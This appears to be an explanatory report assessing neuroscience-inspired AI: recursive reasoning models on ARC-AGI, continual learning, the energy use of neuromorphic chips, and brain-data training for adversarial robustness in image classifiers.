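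The claim that neuroscience inspired attention is the weakest. In a transformer, attention lets each word draw information from the other words in the text, weighted by their relevance. Zador and colleagues trace this to a principle of the cortex, that processing must go selectively to relevant inputs. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, say that the concept of attention in human cognition inspired it. But *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, cites no neuroscience. It justifies the design on engineering grounds, mainly that all the words can be processed in parallel and that information travels a short path between distant words. The attention mechanism came from a 2014 translation paper, whose lead author, Dzmitry Bahdanau, later described an inspiration that drew on his own experience and very little on brain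 science. He recalled thinking of how his eyes had moved back and forth between two texts in school translation exercises, and said that his co-author Yoshua Bengio suggested the word "attention" near the end of the work.

Language models learn by predicting the next word. Rao and colleagues write that AI researchers discovered this objective independently of neuroscience, while neuroscientists were looking for prediction signals in the brain.

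### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A recent design has had the kind of testing that the older ones mostly lacked. In June 2025 Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, presented a small network (HRM) from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. They based it on the observation that higher areas of the cortex integrate information over longer periods than lower areas. HRM has a fast module L and a slow module H, each with an internal state, z_L and z_H. Given an encoded puzzle x, the modules update their states like this:

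- at every step: z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)
- once every T steps: z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

The fast module works on details while the slow module's state stays fixed. The slow module then updates using the result, which changes the context, so the fast module starts again from a new position. Wang and colleagues argue that this prevents a common failure of recurrent networks, which tend to settle on an answer too early and then stop making progress. The network produces its answer from the slow module's state, z_H.

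The two modules run inside an outer loop. After each pass, the network produces an answer, compares it with the correct one during training, updates its weights, and starts another pass from where the last one ended. It can do this up to 16 times, and it learns when to stop.

HRM's best-known result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows two or three input grids with the outputs that a hidden rule produces, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new input. HRM scored 40.3 percent with 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training tasks, while o3-mini-high, a much larger language model, scored 34.5 percent. HRM also solved 55 percent of a set of very hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 puzzles. Wang and colleagues also describe near-perfect accuracy on Sudoku, but they trained the network on 3.8 million puzzles for that result.

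HRM's developers compared it with an ordinary transformer trained on the same data, which scored 21 percent on ARC-AGI-1. They attributed HRM's nearly doubled score to its hierarchical design and learned stopping rule. But HRM differed from the transformer in several ways at once, and the paper had no ablation table to separate their effects.

In August 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, investigated what produced HRM's result. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* first confirmed that the result was real. HRM scored 32 percent on puzzles that its developers could not have trained on. ARC Prize considered this drop from the original result large but within normal variation. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2 percent.

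ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with a plain transformer of the same size and kept everything else the same, including the outer loop. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. With a single pass through the loop, the two performed equally well. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

The loop made a far bigger difference than the hierarchy. Going from one pass to two during training added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of the gain came from the extra passes in training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports scores of 19 percent without the loop and 39 percent with it, compared with 35.7 percent without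 the hierarchy and 39.0 percent with it. Without the loop, the brain-inspired architecture scored slightly below the 21 percent that Wang and colleagues reported for their ordinary transformer.

Wang and colleagues took the idea for the loop partly from the brain. They list the cortex's feedback connections among their sources, and they compare the repeated training steps to neural rhythms that control when the brain learns. But the loop doesn't depend on any fact about the cortex that engineers would otherwise have missed. ARC Prize notes that it resembles the Universal Transformer, an older AI design, and checking and revising an answer is an obvious thing for an engineer to try.

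HRM is also narrower than its name suggests, because it can't be used on a puzzle whose identification code it hasn't trained on. It receives each question with this code instead of the puzzle's examples, and during training it learns which transformation belongs to which code. The training set includes the examples (though not the answers) from the test puzzles. When ARC Prize trained HRM on those puzzles alone, without the 560 others, it still scored 31 percent, so most of its ability came from training on the specific puzzles it was tested on.

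Wang and colleagues offered a different kind of evidence that HRM resembles the brain by measuring how many independent dimensions each module's activity used. After training, the slow module used about three times as many as the fast one. In the mouse cortex, the ratio between high and low areas is about 2.25. An untrained copy of HRM had no such difference. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation. There may also be a more mundane explanation, since the slow module's state has to encode a complete answer, and each of 100 different Sudokus has a different one.

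### Removing the biology

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, thought the biological arguments made it hard to understand why HRM was designed as it was. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps HRM's loop without the biological rationale. She reinterprets z_H as the current draft of the answer and z_L as working notes. A single two-layer network revises the notes six times, then uses them to revise the draft, and repeats the process.

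The version of TRM for ARC-AGI has 7 million parameters. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports scores of 44.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3 and 5.0 percent for HRM. When ARC Prize trained TRM itself, it got 40 and 6.2 percent. Ronan McGovern, in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), reached 6.67 percent on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles within the ARC Prize competition's computing limits. The TRM paper won that competition's top paper award, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

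Jolicoeur-Martineau's ablations on the hard Sudokus test HRM's biological features fairly directly:

| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate networks for notes and answer, as in HRM | 82.4% |
| TRM with seven internal states instead of two | 77.6% |
| TRM with one internal state | 71.9% |
| TRM with HRM's training shortcut | 56.5% |
| HRM | 55.0% |

The last change in TRM replaced a shortcut in HRM's training. To train a recurrent network exactly, the training program has to store every step and work backwards through all of them. Wang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the brain does this, so HRM works backwards through only the last update of each module. Their mathematical justification assumes that the network's state has stopped changing by then, but Jolicoeur-Martineau found that in HRM it usually hasn't. Working backwards through a full round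 of revisions raised accuracy from 56.5 to 87.4 percent. On this task, the feature that Wang and colleagues had praised as more biologically plausible lowered accuracy more than any other in the design.

Two internal states worked better than one or seven. Jolicoeur-Martineau has a simpler explanation for this than a two-level hierarchy. With one state, the network has to store its answer and its intermediate reasoning in the same place, and with seven, it has to split up reasoning that belongs together.

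Later work mostly agrees that the hierarchy is not the main source of HRM's performance. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) summarizes the analyses as finding that recurrence contributes more than hierarchy. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) treats the separate modules as irrelevant and raises HRM's Sudoku score from 54.5 to 96.9 percent by other means, including more varied training data and repeated attempts on slightly altered versions of the puzzle.

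Removing HRM's brain-inspired design made the method simpler and more accurate, but not more general. TRM still depends on puzzle codes, as HRM does. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM's score falls to zero if it receives the wrong code for a puzzle, and that almost 11 points of its score come from voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle.

### Size, cost and the frontier

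When TRM came out in October 2025, it scored higher on ARC-AGI-2 than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 4.9 percent, with a tiny fraction of the parameters. But Jolicoeur-Martineau's results table already listed Grok 4 at 16 percent. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6 percent and the winner of its competition, which limits computing power, at 24 percent. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, scored above 90 percent on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

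| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 2% | $1.68 |
| TRM | 7 million | 6.2% | $2.10 |
| Competition winner, 2025 | Not given | 24% | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | Undisclosed | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Undisclosed | Above 90% | Not given |

The costs are surprisingly high for networks as small as 7 million parameters. This is partly because HRM's figure includes training, since the network has to train on the test puzzles' examples before it can answer. The figure for a commercial model includes only the charge for using it, and its developer has already paid for the training. Recursion also takes a lot of computation, and HRM's 16 passes amount to 384 layers of processing. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reusing the same layers saves parameters but not much computation, and that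 running each puzzle in many altered versions multiplies the computation further.

The small networks' results are still an achievement, because these networks started from random weights and learned from roughly a thousand puzzles, while the large models were first trained on an enormous amount of text. An engineer who needs to solve one type of puzzle with few examples and one graphics card might well choose TRM. The large models solve these puzzles and many other problems, and no result so far shows that HRM's design would improve those models.

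### Learning after deployment

Continual learning, in which a model learns new skills without losing old ones, looks like a better opportunity for neuroscience. Brains do this, but ordinary neural networks suffer from catastrophic forgetting because training on a new task changes the weights that old tasks depend on.

Neuroscientists have suggested two remedies. One, known as complementary learning systems, is the replay between fast and slow memories that Zador and colleagues suggest copying. The other is that the brain protects the particular synapses that store something important. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind turned the idea of protected synapses into an algorithm, elastic weight consolidation, in 2017. When the network learns a new task, it minimises

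L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ,old)²

Here Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on weight i, so the penalty is large for changing an important weight and almost zero for changing one that barely matters.

Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias compared elastic weight consolidation with replay in *Three Scenarios for Continual Learning* (2019). Their networks learned handwritten digits two at a time. Elastic weight consolidation worked very well in final tests where the network was given the pair each digit came from. When the network had to choose among all ten digits, it got about 20 percent right, no better than a network with no protection, because it could still recognize only the last pair. A network that generated and replayed imitations of the earlier digits got about 91 percent right. Replay clearly worked better on this harder test, although digits are very easy images.

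More biological detail can help. In 2020 van de Ven, Hava Siegelmann and Tolias had a network replay its own internal representations instead of whole images, because the brain probably doesn't regenerate what reached the eye. They combined this with several other changes and tested what each one contributed. The combined method beat standard generative replay on photographs of 100 kinds of object, but performed well below a network trained on all the photographs together.

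However, simple methods that store real examples have been hard to beat. Ameya Prabhu, Philip Torr and Puneet Dokania (2020) tested a deliberately crude program called GDumb, which keeps a balanced sample of past data and trains a new network from scratch on it whenever one is needed. GDumb outperformed many specialised methods in the settings their developers had chosen. In 2023 Prabhu and other colleagues gave every method the same limited amount of computation on much larger image collections, and none of the elaborate methods beat training on a uniform random sample of everything stored. These results support the broad idea of replay, that a learner should keep and revisit old episodes, but not copying how the hippocampus selects or compresses them, at least where storage is cheap.

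Two designs from 2025 try to let language models learn during use. In *Nested Learning* (2025), Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google compare today's language models to patients with a form of amnesia who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. They describe a model as a set of nested learning processes that run at different speeds, which they liken to brain rhythms of different frequencies. Their test model, Hope, has a chain of memory blocks. Some blocks change their weights often as text comes in, while others change only after much longer stretches, so the slow blocks can retain what the fast ones overwrite. Hope also contains a component that learns how to modify its own updates.

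The largest version of Hope in the main comparison had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). It averaged about 57 percent on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with about 52 percent for a transformer of the same size. Titans, an earlier Google design that also updates a memory while it reads, came within half a point of Hope, so most of that gain was not new. Titans is the fairer baseline for judging Hope's range of speeds, and the extra speeds added very little on these tests. Multiple-choice tests of common sense are also a poor measure of whether a system could learn on the job for months.

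The Dragon Hatchling, a language model from the company Pathway, stays closer to biology. Adrian Kosowski and colleagues (2025) describe it as a large network of simple neurons that interact only with their neighbours. As the model processes text, connections strengthen by Hebb's rule and serve as its working memory. Only about 5 percent of the neurons are active at a time. In their tests, versions with 10 million to 1 billion parameters performed about as well as transformers modelled on GPT-2, a 2019 design, that were trained on the same data.

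Matching a transformer with a more brain-like network is interesting for neuroscience, and the sparse activity may make the model easier to interpret. But it doesn't improve ability, and GPT-2 is an old baseline. The Hebbian part also resembles existing AI methods. For each new word, the version that runs on graphics processors adds a product of two activity patterns to its memory. This is the same basic operation as in "linear attention", a variant of the transformer's attention mechanism that takes less computation. Zador and colleagues likewise suggest that fast-changing synapses could serve as a context window. But a more brain-like context window doesn't solve the main problem, which is turning what the model has read into lasting knowledge. The Dragon Hatchling's long-term weights come from gradient descent and stay fixed while the model is in use, so it needs some further mechanism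 to do this.

### What happens with more data

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* implies that a design should be judged by whether it keeps its advantage as computing power grows. Researchers have tested this properly for convolutional networks. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained a transformer on images cut into small patches (*An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*). Unlike a convolutional network, it had almost no built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together. It was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size after training on about 1.3 million images, but as good or better after training on 300 million. Researchers at DeepMind reported in 2023 that convolutional networks could keep up with transformers when given as much data and computation. The assumption borrowed from the visual cortex therefore helped networks with limited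 data but made little difference once they had enough.

TRM may be another example of this. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that adding layers made the model perform worse, because a larger network memorised its few training puzzles. She suspects that recursion works so well because it allows a long computation with few parameters, which limits overfitting, but says she has no theory for this. If she is right, the advantage should shrink as training data become plentiful.

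The results for Hope and the Dragon Hatchling don't show whether brain-inspired architectures would improve frontier language models. Their largest versions in these comparisons had around a billion parameters, while Jolicoeur-Martineau's table lists Grok 4 at 1.7 trillion. A gain at a billion parameters might grow, persist or disappear at a thousand times that size. Finding out would require training a brain-inspired model and its baseline at several sizes and checking whether the gap holds. Until someone does that, brain-inspired architectures have better prospects in fields where data will stay scarce, such as robotics, where robots have to learn from their own falls.

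## Can hardware built like neurons cut the energy AI uses?

Neuromorphic chips could be worth building even if studying the brain does nothing more to improve how AI learns or reasons, because they might run similar networks on less electricity. Engineers have now run small language models on these chips and measured the energy used. However, many of the largest reported savings are calculations for models that have run only on GPUs (graphics processors).

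### Why moving data costs energy

Engineers often estimate the energy needed to move data using figures that Mark Horowitz of Stanford University published in 2014 for chips with 45-nanometre features. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a running total takes about 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Reading 64 bits takes 10 to 100 picojoules from memory on the same chip, but 1,300 to 2,600 from a separate memory chip. Since 64 bits hold four 16-bit weights, reading each weight from the separate chip takes 325 to 650 picojoules, a few hundred times as much as the arithmetic.

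A standard language model writing for one user has to read nearly all its weights for every token. Data centres reduce the energy this takes per user by batching, which means reading each weight once and using it on text from many users. With 100 users in a batch, each user's share of the energy for reading weights falls to a hundredth. A robot or a hearing aid usually has only one user, so batching can't save it much energy.

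Neuromorphic chips reduce this energy use by keeping the weights beside the processing cores. Intel's Loihi 2 has 120 cores that can each simulate up to 8,192 neurons. The cores are also event-driven, so a neuron whose output is zero sends no message and triggers no computation in the neurons it connects to.

### A spiking neuron, step by step

In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, the voltage changes continuously. A digital chip calculates it in steps:

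v_t = λ · v_(t−1) + x_t

Here x_t is the input at step t, and λ is the fraction of the voltage that remains after one step of leaking. With λ = 0.8, a threshold of 1 and a reset to zero after each spike, five steps might look like this:

| Step | Input | Voltage | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.8 | No |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.04 | Yes, then reset to 0 |
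| 4 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | No |

The timing of the inputs affects when the neuron spikes. If the third input had arrived one step later, the voltage would have reached only 0.912 at step 4, and the neuron would not have spiked until step 5.

A spike always has the value 1, so the receiving neuron just adds the connection's weight and doesn't need to multiply. In the four silent steps, the chip doesn't have to read the weight at all. Suppose that a share a of the units spike at each step, and that the network needs T steps to process one input. Compared with an ordinary network that has the same connections and processes the input once, the energy is roughly

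E_spiking / E_ordinary = a · T · (E_read + E_add) / (E_read + E_multiply-add)

If reading the weights uses most of the energy, the energy ratio is close to a · T. With 5 percent of units active over four steps, the spiking network uses about 20 percent as much energy. With 30 percent active, it uses about 120 percent, even though each operation uses less energy. The formula also leaves out the energy for updating voltages, sending messages and keeping an idle chip switched on.

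*Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (2024) likewise finds that data movement often dominates energy use, and that a spiking network saves energy there only if it makes good use of its inactivity. The spiking network in *Joint A-SNN* (2023), for example, was estimated to use 12.5 times less energy for arithmetic than an ordinary network but slightly more for moving data, and still less in total.

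### The brain and the data centre

Advocates often compare the energy of training a model with that of a human brain. Zador and colleagues give about 50 gigawatt-hours for training a frontier model and about 20 watts for the brain. Over 20 years, the brain uses

20 W × 24 hours × 365 days × 20 years ≈ 3.5 megawatt-hours

Training the model therefore takes about 14,000 times as much energy as running a brain from birth to the age of 20.

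This comparison leaves out the energy used during evolution, which nobody knows how to quantify. A newborn's brain already has a useful structure, which Zador and colleagues themselves attribute to "uncountable" training trials over evolutionary history. But an engineer who could copy what evolution found wouldn't have to spend that energy again, so evolution may help explain the gap without making it permanent. Language models also benefit from energy spent earlier, by the people who wrote their training text.

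It also leaves out that a developer can train a model once and then run copies for everyone, while each person has to learn separately. Divided among 100 million users, 50 gigawatt-hours is 500 watt-hours each, which one brain uses in 25 hours.

Measured by energy per task, the brain may have no advantage over AI for short pieces of writing. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. A 20-watt brain uses that much in 43 seconds, and most people would need longer than that to write a useful answer. However, Google was reporting on its own product, and an AI agent that works for hours uses far more energy.

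Everyday use can also quickly consume more energy than training. At 0.24 watt-hours each, about 210 billion prompts would use 50 gigawatt-hours. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT was receiving 2.5 billion prompts a day. At that rate, it would receive 210 billion in less than three months. Neuromorphic chips mostly run already-trained models, so any large energy saving from them would come from everyday use.

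### Measurements on neuromorphic chips

*Sustainable AI* (2025) warns that simple theoretical comparisons of spiking and ordinary networks don't match what engineers observe, because the result depends on the hardware, data and implementation. Direct measurements are better evidence. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report some in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, for which they ran a language model with 370 million parameters on 24 Loihi 2 chips. Most of the model's weights take one of three values, which lets the chips replace multiplication with addition. The model also keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of a record of every word, so its energy per token doesn't rise as the text gets longer.

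The main baselines were two transformers of similar size running on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices. This table also includes Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU. Each figure is that system's best result across texts of 500 to 16,000 tokens.

| Model and hardware | Writing, millijoules per token | Reading a prompt, millijoules per token |
|---|---|---|
| 370M model, Loihi 2 | 405 | 3.7 |
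| Llama-style 400M transformer, Jetson | 719 | 6.8 |
| Qwen 500M transformer, Jetson | 785 | 4.4 |
| Same 370M model as on Loihi 2, H100 | 9,800 | 0.9 |
| 370M transformer, H100 | 5,500 | 3.8 |

Loihi 2 used 44 percent less energy than the better Jetson result when writing text. Its 24 chips drew more power, about 17 watts compared with the Jetson's 11, but they were almost three times as fast. However, the models differed as well as the chips. The transformers used 16-bit numbers, while the Loihi model used smaller 8-bit weights. The Loihi model also scored lower, averaging about 40 percent on six language tests, compared with 51 percent for the Qwen model. Abreu and colleagues also left out the layers that turn words into numbers and back, which would need about seven more chips.

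Running the same model, the H100 used over 10,000 times less energy per token to read a long prompt than to write for one user, because when reading it can process thousands of tokens together and reuse each weight it fetches. Batching many users' requests provides a similar benefit when writing, so Loihi 2's huge advantage over a nearly idle H100 is weak evidence of how the two chips would compare in a busy data centre.

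Abreu and colleagues first estimated Loihi 2's energy use at 59 millijoules per token, based on a test on one chip. The 24-chip system used almost seven times as much. They had not counted the time and power needed for communication between chips. They expect further optimisation to bring the figure down towards 59 millijoules, but the gap is a good reason to distrust savings that nobody has measured on a complete system.

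IBM's NorthPole chip stores weights beside its processors but doesn't use spikes. In 2024 Rathinakumar Appuswamy and colleagues at IBM reported that 16 NorthPole cards ran a 3-billion-parameter language model at 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts. That is about 24 millijoules per token, not counting the rest of the server. NorthPole was 72.7 times as energy-efficient as the GPU with the fastest response. Its energy advantage over the most efficient GPU was smaller, but it responded 46.9 times faster.

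In 2023, Khaleelulla Khan Nazeer and colleagues ran an event-driven language model on SpiNNaker 2, a chip developed in Dresden and Manchester. The model performed as well as LSTMs, an older type of network that transformers have largely replaced. The researchers reported that the chip used significantly less energy than conventional hardware when processing one input at a time.

The developers of all three chips took part in these studies, so none of the results is independent. The results also don't show that the savings come from spikes. The units in the Loihi model exchange 16-bit values, and NorthPole doesn't use spikes. Keeping memory close to the processor looks like the more useful idea. One open question in a longer report on the NSF workshop, by Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, is whether binary spikes still make sense.

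### The SpikingBrain models

The largest models in this line of research run on GPUs. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, converted Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, into models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. They trained both on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. On Nvidia H100s, the smaller model began answering a 1-million-token prompt 26.5 times sooner than Qwen. For 4 million tokens, they estimated a speed-up of more than 100 times by extrapolating Qwen's results. These gains come from forms of attention that avoid comparing every word with every other word, not from spikes.

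To produce spikes, the software divides each activation (the number a unit passes on) by a threshold, rounds the result to an integer and writes it in binary. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so it becomes a spike in the first step and another in the third. If the connection's weight is w, the receiving unit adds w and then 4w, the same as multiplying w by 5. On a GPU, the software skips the spikes and uses the integer directly.

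Pan and colleagues counted an average of 1.13 spikes per activation. At 0.03 picojoules per addition, each activation uses 0.034 picojoules, which is 97.7 percent less than a 16-bit multiply-add and 85.2 percent less than an 8-bit one. The calculation uses published figures for 45-nanometre chips and covers only the arithmetic.

Including the energy needed to read weights from memory cuts the saving from 85 percent to about 20, if each 8-bit weight takes 12.5 picojoules to read, Horowitz's upper figure for on-chip memory. A chip could skip reading the weights for activations that produced no spike, but those were only 18.4 percent of the total. With memory included, an ordinary 8-bit operation takes 12.73 picojoules and the spiking version averages 10.23. The saving would be somewhat larger on a chip whose memory uses less energy.

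In April 2026, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, in *SpikingBrain2.0*, again tested their model's speed on Nvidia GPUs, but they also designed a circuit for its spiking calculations and simulated it in detail. At 500 megahertz, the simulated circuit drew 317 milliwatts, 46.5 percent less than the 593 drawn by an ordinary 8-bit design, which is a fairer baseline than 16-bit arithmetic. But these figures measure power, which is energy per second, and the spiking circuit receives each number over as many as seven steps. If it takes longer to do the same work, the energy saving would be smaller than 46.5 percent and could disappear.

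*Energy-Efficient and Dequantization-Free Q-LLMs* (2025) models the energy used by both arithmetic and data movement for another spiking method, and reports savings of up to 78.5 percent. That maximum is relative to GPTQ, which compresses a model's weights but leaves its activations at 16 bits. This result is also modelled, although the energy figures for arithmetic came from circuit designs.

### What stands in the way

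Spiking networks are difficult to train because gradient descent uses the slope of a neuron's output, meaning how much the output would change if the voltage changed slightly. A spiking neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and the slope is zero almost everywhere else, which gives no guidance for training. Engineers usually substitute a smooth curve for the jump when they calculate the slopes. They also have to work backwards through every time step, as with other recurrent networks.

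Pan and colleagues found that the leak and reset caused problems in large models. A fixed threshold can also leave some neurons silent and others firing constantly. They removed the leak and made the threshold depend on the average size of the input. These changes made the method practical, but the result is close to the integer rounding that engineers already use to compress ordinary networks.

Most AI models are also a poor match for event-driven chips, because they multiply large tables of numbers in which few entries are zero. Zador and colleagues think wider use will require algorithms designed for events from the start, rather than dense models that engineers prune afterwards. They also suggest "spikes" that carry several bits, which would make it easier to move existing models to neuromorphic chips.

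On-chip memory limits the size of those models. A model with 370 million parameters needed 24 Loihi 2 chips. At the same ratio, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 65,000 chips. The largest Loihi 2 system has 1,152.

Writing the software also takes extra work. Abreu and colleagues had to write low-level code for the neurons and replace standard functions with approximations that use only integers. Even a routine step that rescales a layer's activity needed extra neurons to add up the layer's values. Pan and colleagues wrote a separate GPU version of their 2026 model because neuromorphic hardware is "not yet widely available".

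Meanwhile, GPUs keep improving. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips was rising by about 40 percent a year. At that rate, a new chip's twofold advantage disappears in about two years, less time than it usually takes to design and manufacture one. Better software also helps, and Google says the energy used by its median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. A neuromorphic chip for data centres would need a much bigger efficiency advantage than Loihi 2 has shown.

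The prospects are better for small devices that have to stay on while little is happening. An event camera, for example, sends a signal only when the brightness changes somewhere in its view, so a chip processing those signals can stay mostly idle. Abreu and colleagues cite earlier work on signal processing in which Loihi 2 was orders of magnitude more efficient than the alternatives. Those savings could matter for robots, hearing aids and brain implants, but they would do little to reduce the electricity that large language models use.

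### Cheaper computing and oversight

Zador and colleagues regard AI's high energy use as a problem partly because it concentrates the technology in a few companies. Some proposals for controlling AI rely on that concentration. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can use chips to control AI, because large clusters are easy to detect, chips can be counted, and few companies make them. They also warned that more efficient hardware and algorithms would weaken this approach.

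Cheaper computing wouldn't necessarily help small developers catch up. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown pointed out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that it lets more people afford to train a model of a given ability, but also lets the richest developers train better ones. The leaders would probably still reach dangerous capabilities first, and governments would then have less time before many others had them too.

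Neuromorphic chips pose little threat to chip counting at present, because developers still train large models on GPUs. SpikingBrain is more relevant to export controls, because its 76-billion-parameter model was trained on MetaX GPUs, without Nvidia hardware. The workshop roadmap's long-term goal, a machine that matches today's large clusters on less than a kilowatt, would be a much greater challenge. It could run from an ordinary wall socket, so inspectors could no longer find it by looking for a data centre or its power supply.

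## Does training AI on brain recordings make it more robust?

Researchers who train AI on brain recordings have tried hardest to transfer adversarial robustness from brains to models. This is the ability to give correct answers on inputs that have been slightly altered to fool the model. Mineault and colleagues show a photograph of a chihuahua that an image classifier confidently labels a microwave after a change too small for a person to notice. Similar attacks work on language models and superhuman Go programs.

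One explanation is that a classifier learns any pattern that predicts the right label in its training images. Some of these patterns, such as the shape of a dog's head, survive small changes to the pixels. Others are faint textures that people ignore and an attacker can easily alter. Evolution may have favoured brains that rely on the patterns that survive such changes. If so, training a network's internal activity to resemble a brain's might make the network rely on them too.

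The usual defence is adversarial training, which repeatedly generates attacks on the network and trains it to label the attacked images correctly. This works but takes a lot of computation. According to Mineault and colleagues, the most robust classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, took about as much computation to train as GPT-3.5 and still did worse than people.

### Comparing a network with a brain

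Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, trained image classifiers with a task loss and a weighted brain term:

L = L_task + α · L_similarity

Here the task is labelling pictures, so L_task penalises wrong labels.

A network's units don't correspond one-to-one with an animal's neurons, so Li and colleagues compared relationships between images instead. If two pictures produce similar activity in the brain, they should also produce similar activity in the network. Here is a made-up example with two neurons:

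| Image | Spikes from neurons 1 and 2 | After subtracting each neuron's average of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat A | 5, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Cat B | 4, 5 | 1, 2 |
| Truck | 0, 0 | −3, −3 |

The cosine similarity of two images is the sum of the products of their adjusted responses, divided by the lengths of the two lists:

S(cat A, cat B) = (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √5) = 0.8

S(cat A, truck) = (2 × −3 + 1 × −3) / (√5 × √18) ≈ −0.95

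A value of 1 means the same pattern of activity, and −1 means the opposite pattern. Suppose the network's own similarity for the two cats is only 0.3. The penalty for that pair is

[arctanh(0.3) − arctanh(0.8)]² ≈ 0.62

The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so errors there count more. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make the network's representations of the two cats more similar, while the task loss keeps the labels correct.

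### The mouse and monkey experiments

Li and colleagues showed mice 5,100 grey photographs while recording about 8,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area for vision. Single responses were very noisy, so the researchers trained a digital twin, a model that predicts the neurons' responses, and used its predictions to calculate how similar the responses to different photographs were. Networks trained on the raw recordings did not gain the same robustness.

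With heavy random noise added to the test images, the mouse-trained network labelled about 50 percent correctly, compared with about 20 percent for an ordinary network. Li and colleagues also tested the networks against deliberate attacks, which are harder to withstand. They measured how much an attacker had to change the pixels to fool each network, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. A larger change means a more robust network.

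| Training | Median change needed to fool the network |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0025 |
| Similarity to another artificial network (VGG) | 0.0028 |
| Similarity to shuffled mouse data | 0.0030 |
| Similarity to mouse data | 0.0034 |
| Adversarial training | 0.029 |

The mouse data made the network 36 percent harder to fool, while adversarial training made it almost twelve times harder. Li and colleagues point out that adversarial training takes more computation and protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. This is a reasonable defence of a method that was not designed to stop attacks, but the difference is still very large.

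Later experiments used monkeys, whose vision is closer to ours. Mineault and colleagues collected the gains over ordinary networks, and some look much more impressive. In this table, IT is the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area that represents whole objects.

| Brain data | How the researchers used it | Test | Gain in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 mouse V1 neurons | Similarity loss | Random noise | 22.5 |
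| 458 macaque V1 neurons | Network also predicted their responses | Common image distortions | 9.0 |
| 188 macaque IT neurons | Similarity loss | Weak attack, familiar type of image | 20.9 |
| 188 macaque IT neurons | Similarity loss | Weak attack, unfamiliar type of image | 11.1 |
| 102 macaque V1 neurons | Fixed V1-like first stage (VOneNet) | Strong attack | 18.1 to 37.1 |

The attacks on the IT-trained networks could change each pixel by at most 0.001 or 0.002. The standard tests of robust classifiers for ordinary photographs allow changes of up to 4/255, or about 0.016, which is 8 to 16 times as much. A defence that works against the smaller changes may fail completely against the larger ones.

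VOneNet has the largest but most doubtful robustness gains, and it isn't trained on brain recordings. Its first stage is a fixed bank of edge filters whose sizes and angles follow measurements of real neurons (*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, 2024). The filters feed simulated simple and complex cells, and the model then adds random noise like that of real neurons. An ordinary network processes the result.

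The noise makes robustness harder to test. Most strong attacks use a network's gradients, which show how changing each pixel would change the network's loss. If a defence scrambles the gradients, an attack can fail even though small changes that fool the network still exist, a problem called gradient masking. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tried to test seven VOneNet models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. AutoAttack would not run on the models because of the way they alter gradients. The researchers concluded that the earlier results might overstate the models' robustness, but did not measure by how much.

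### Does it have to be brain data?

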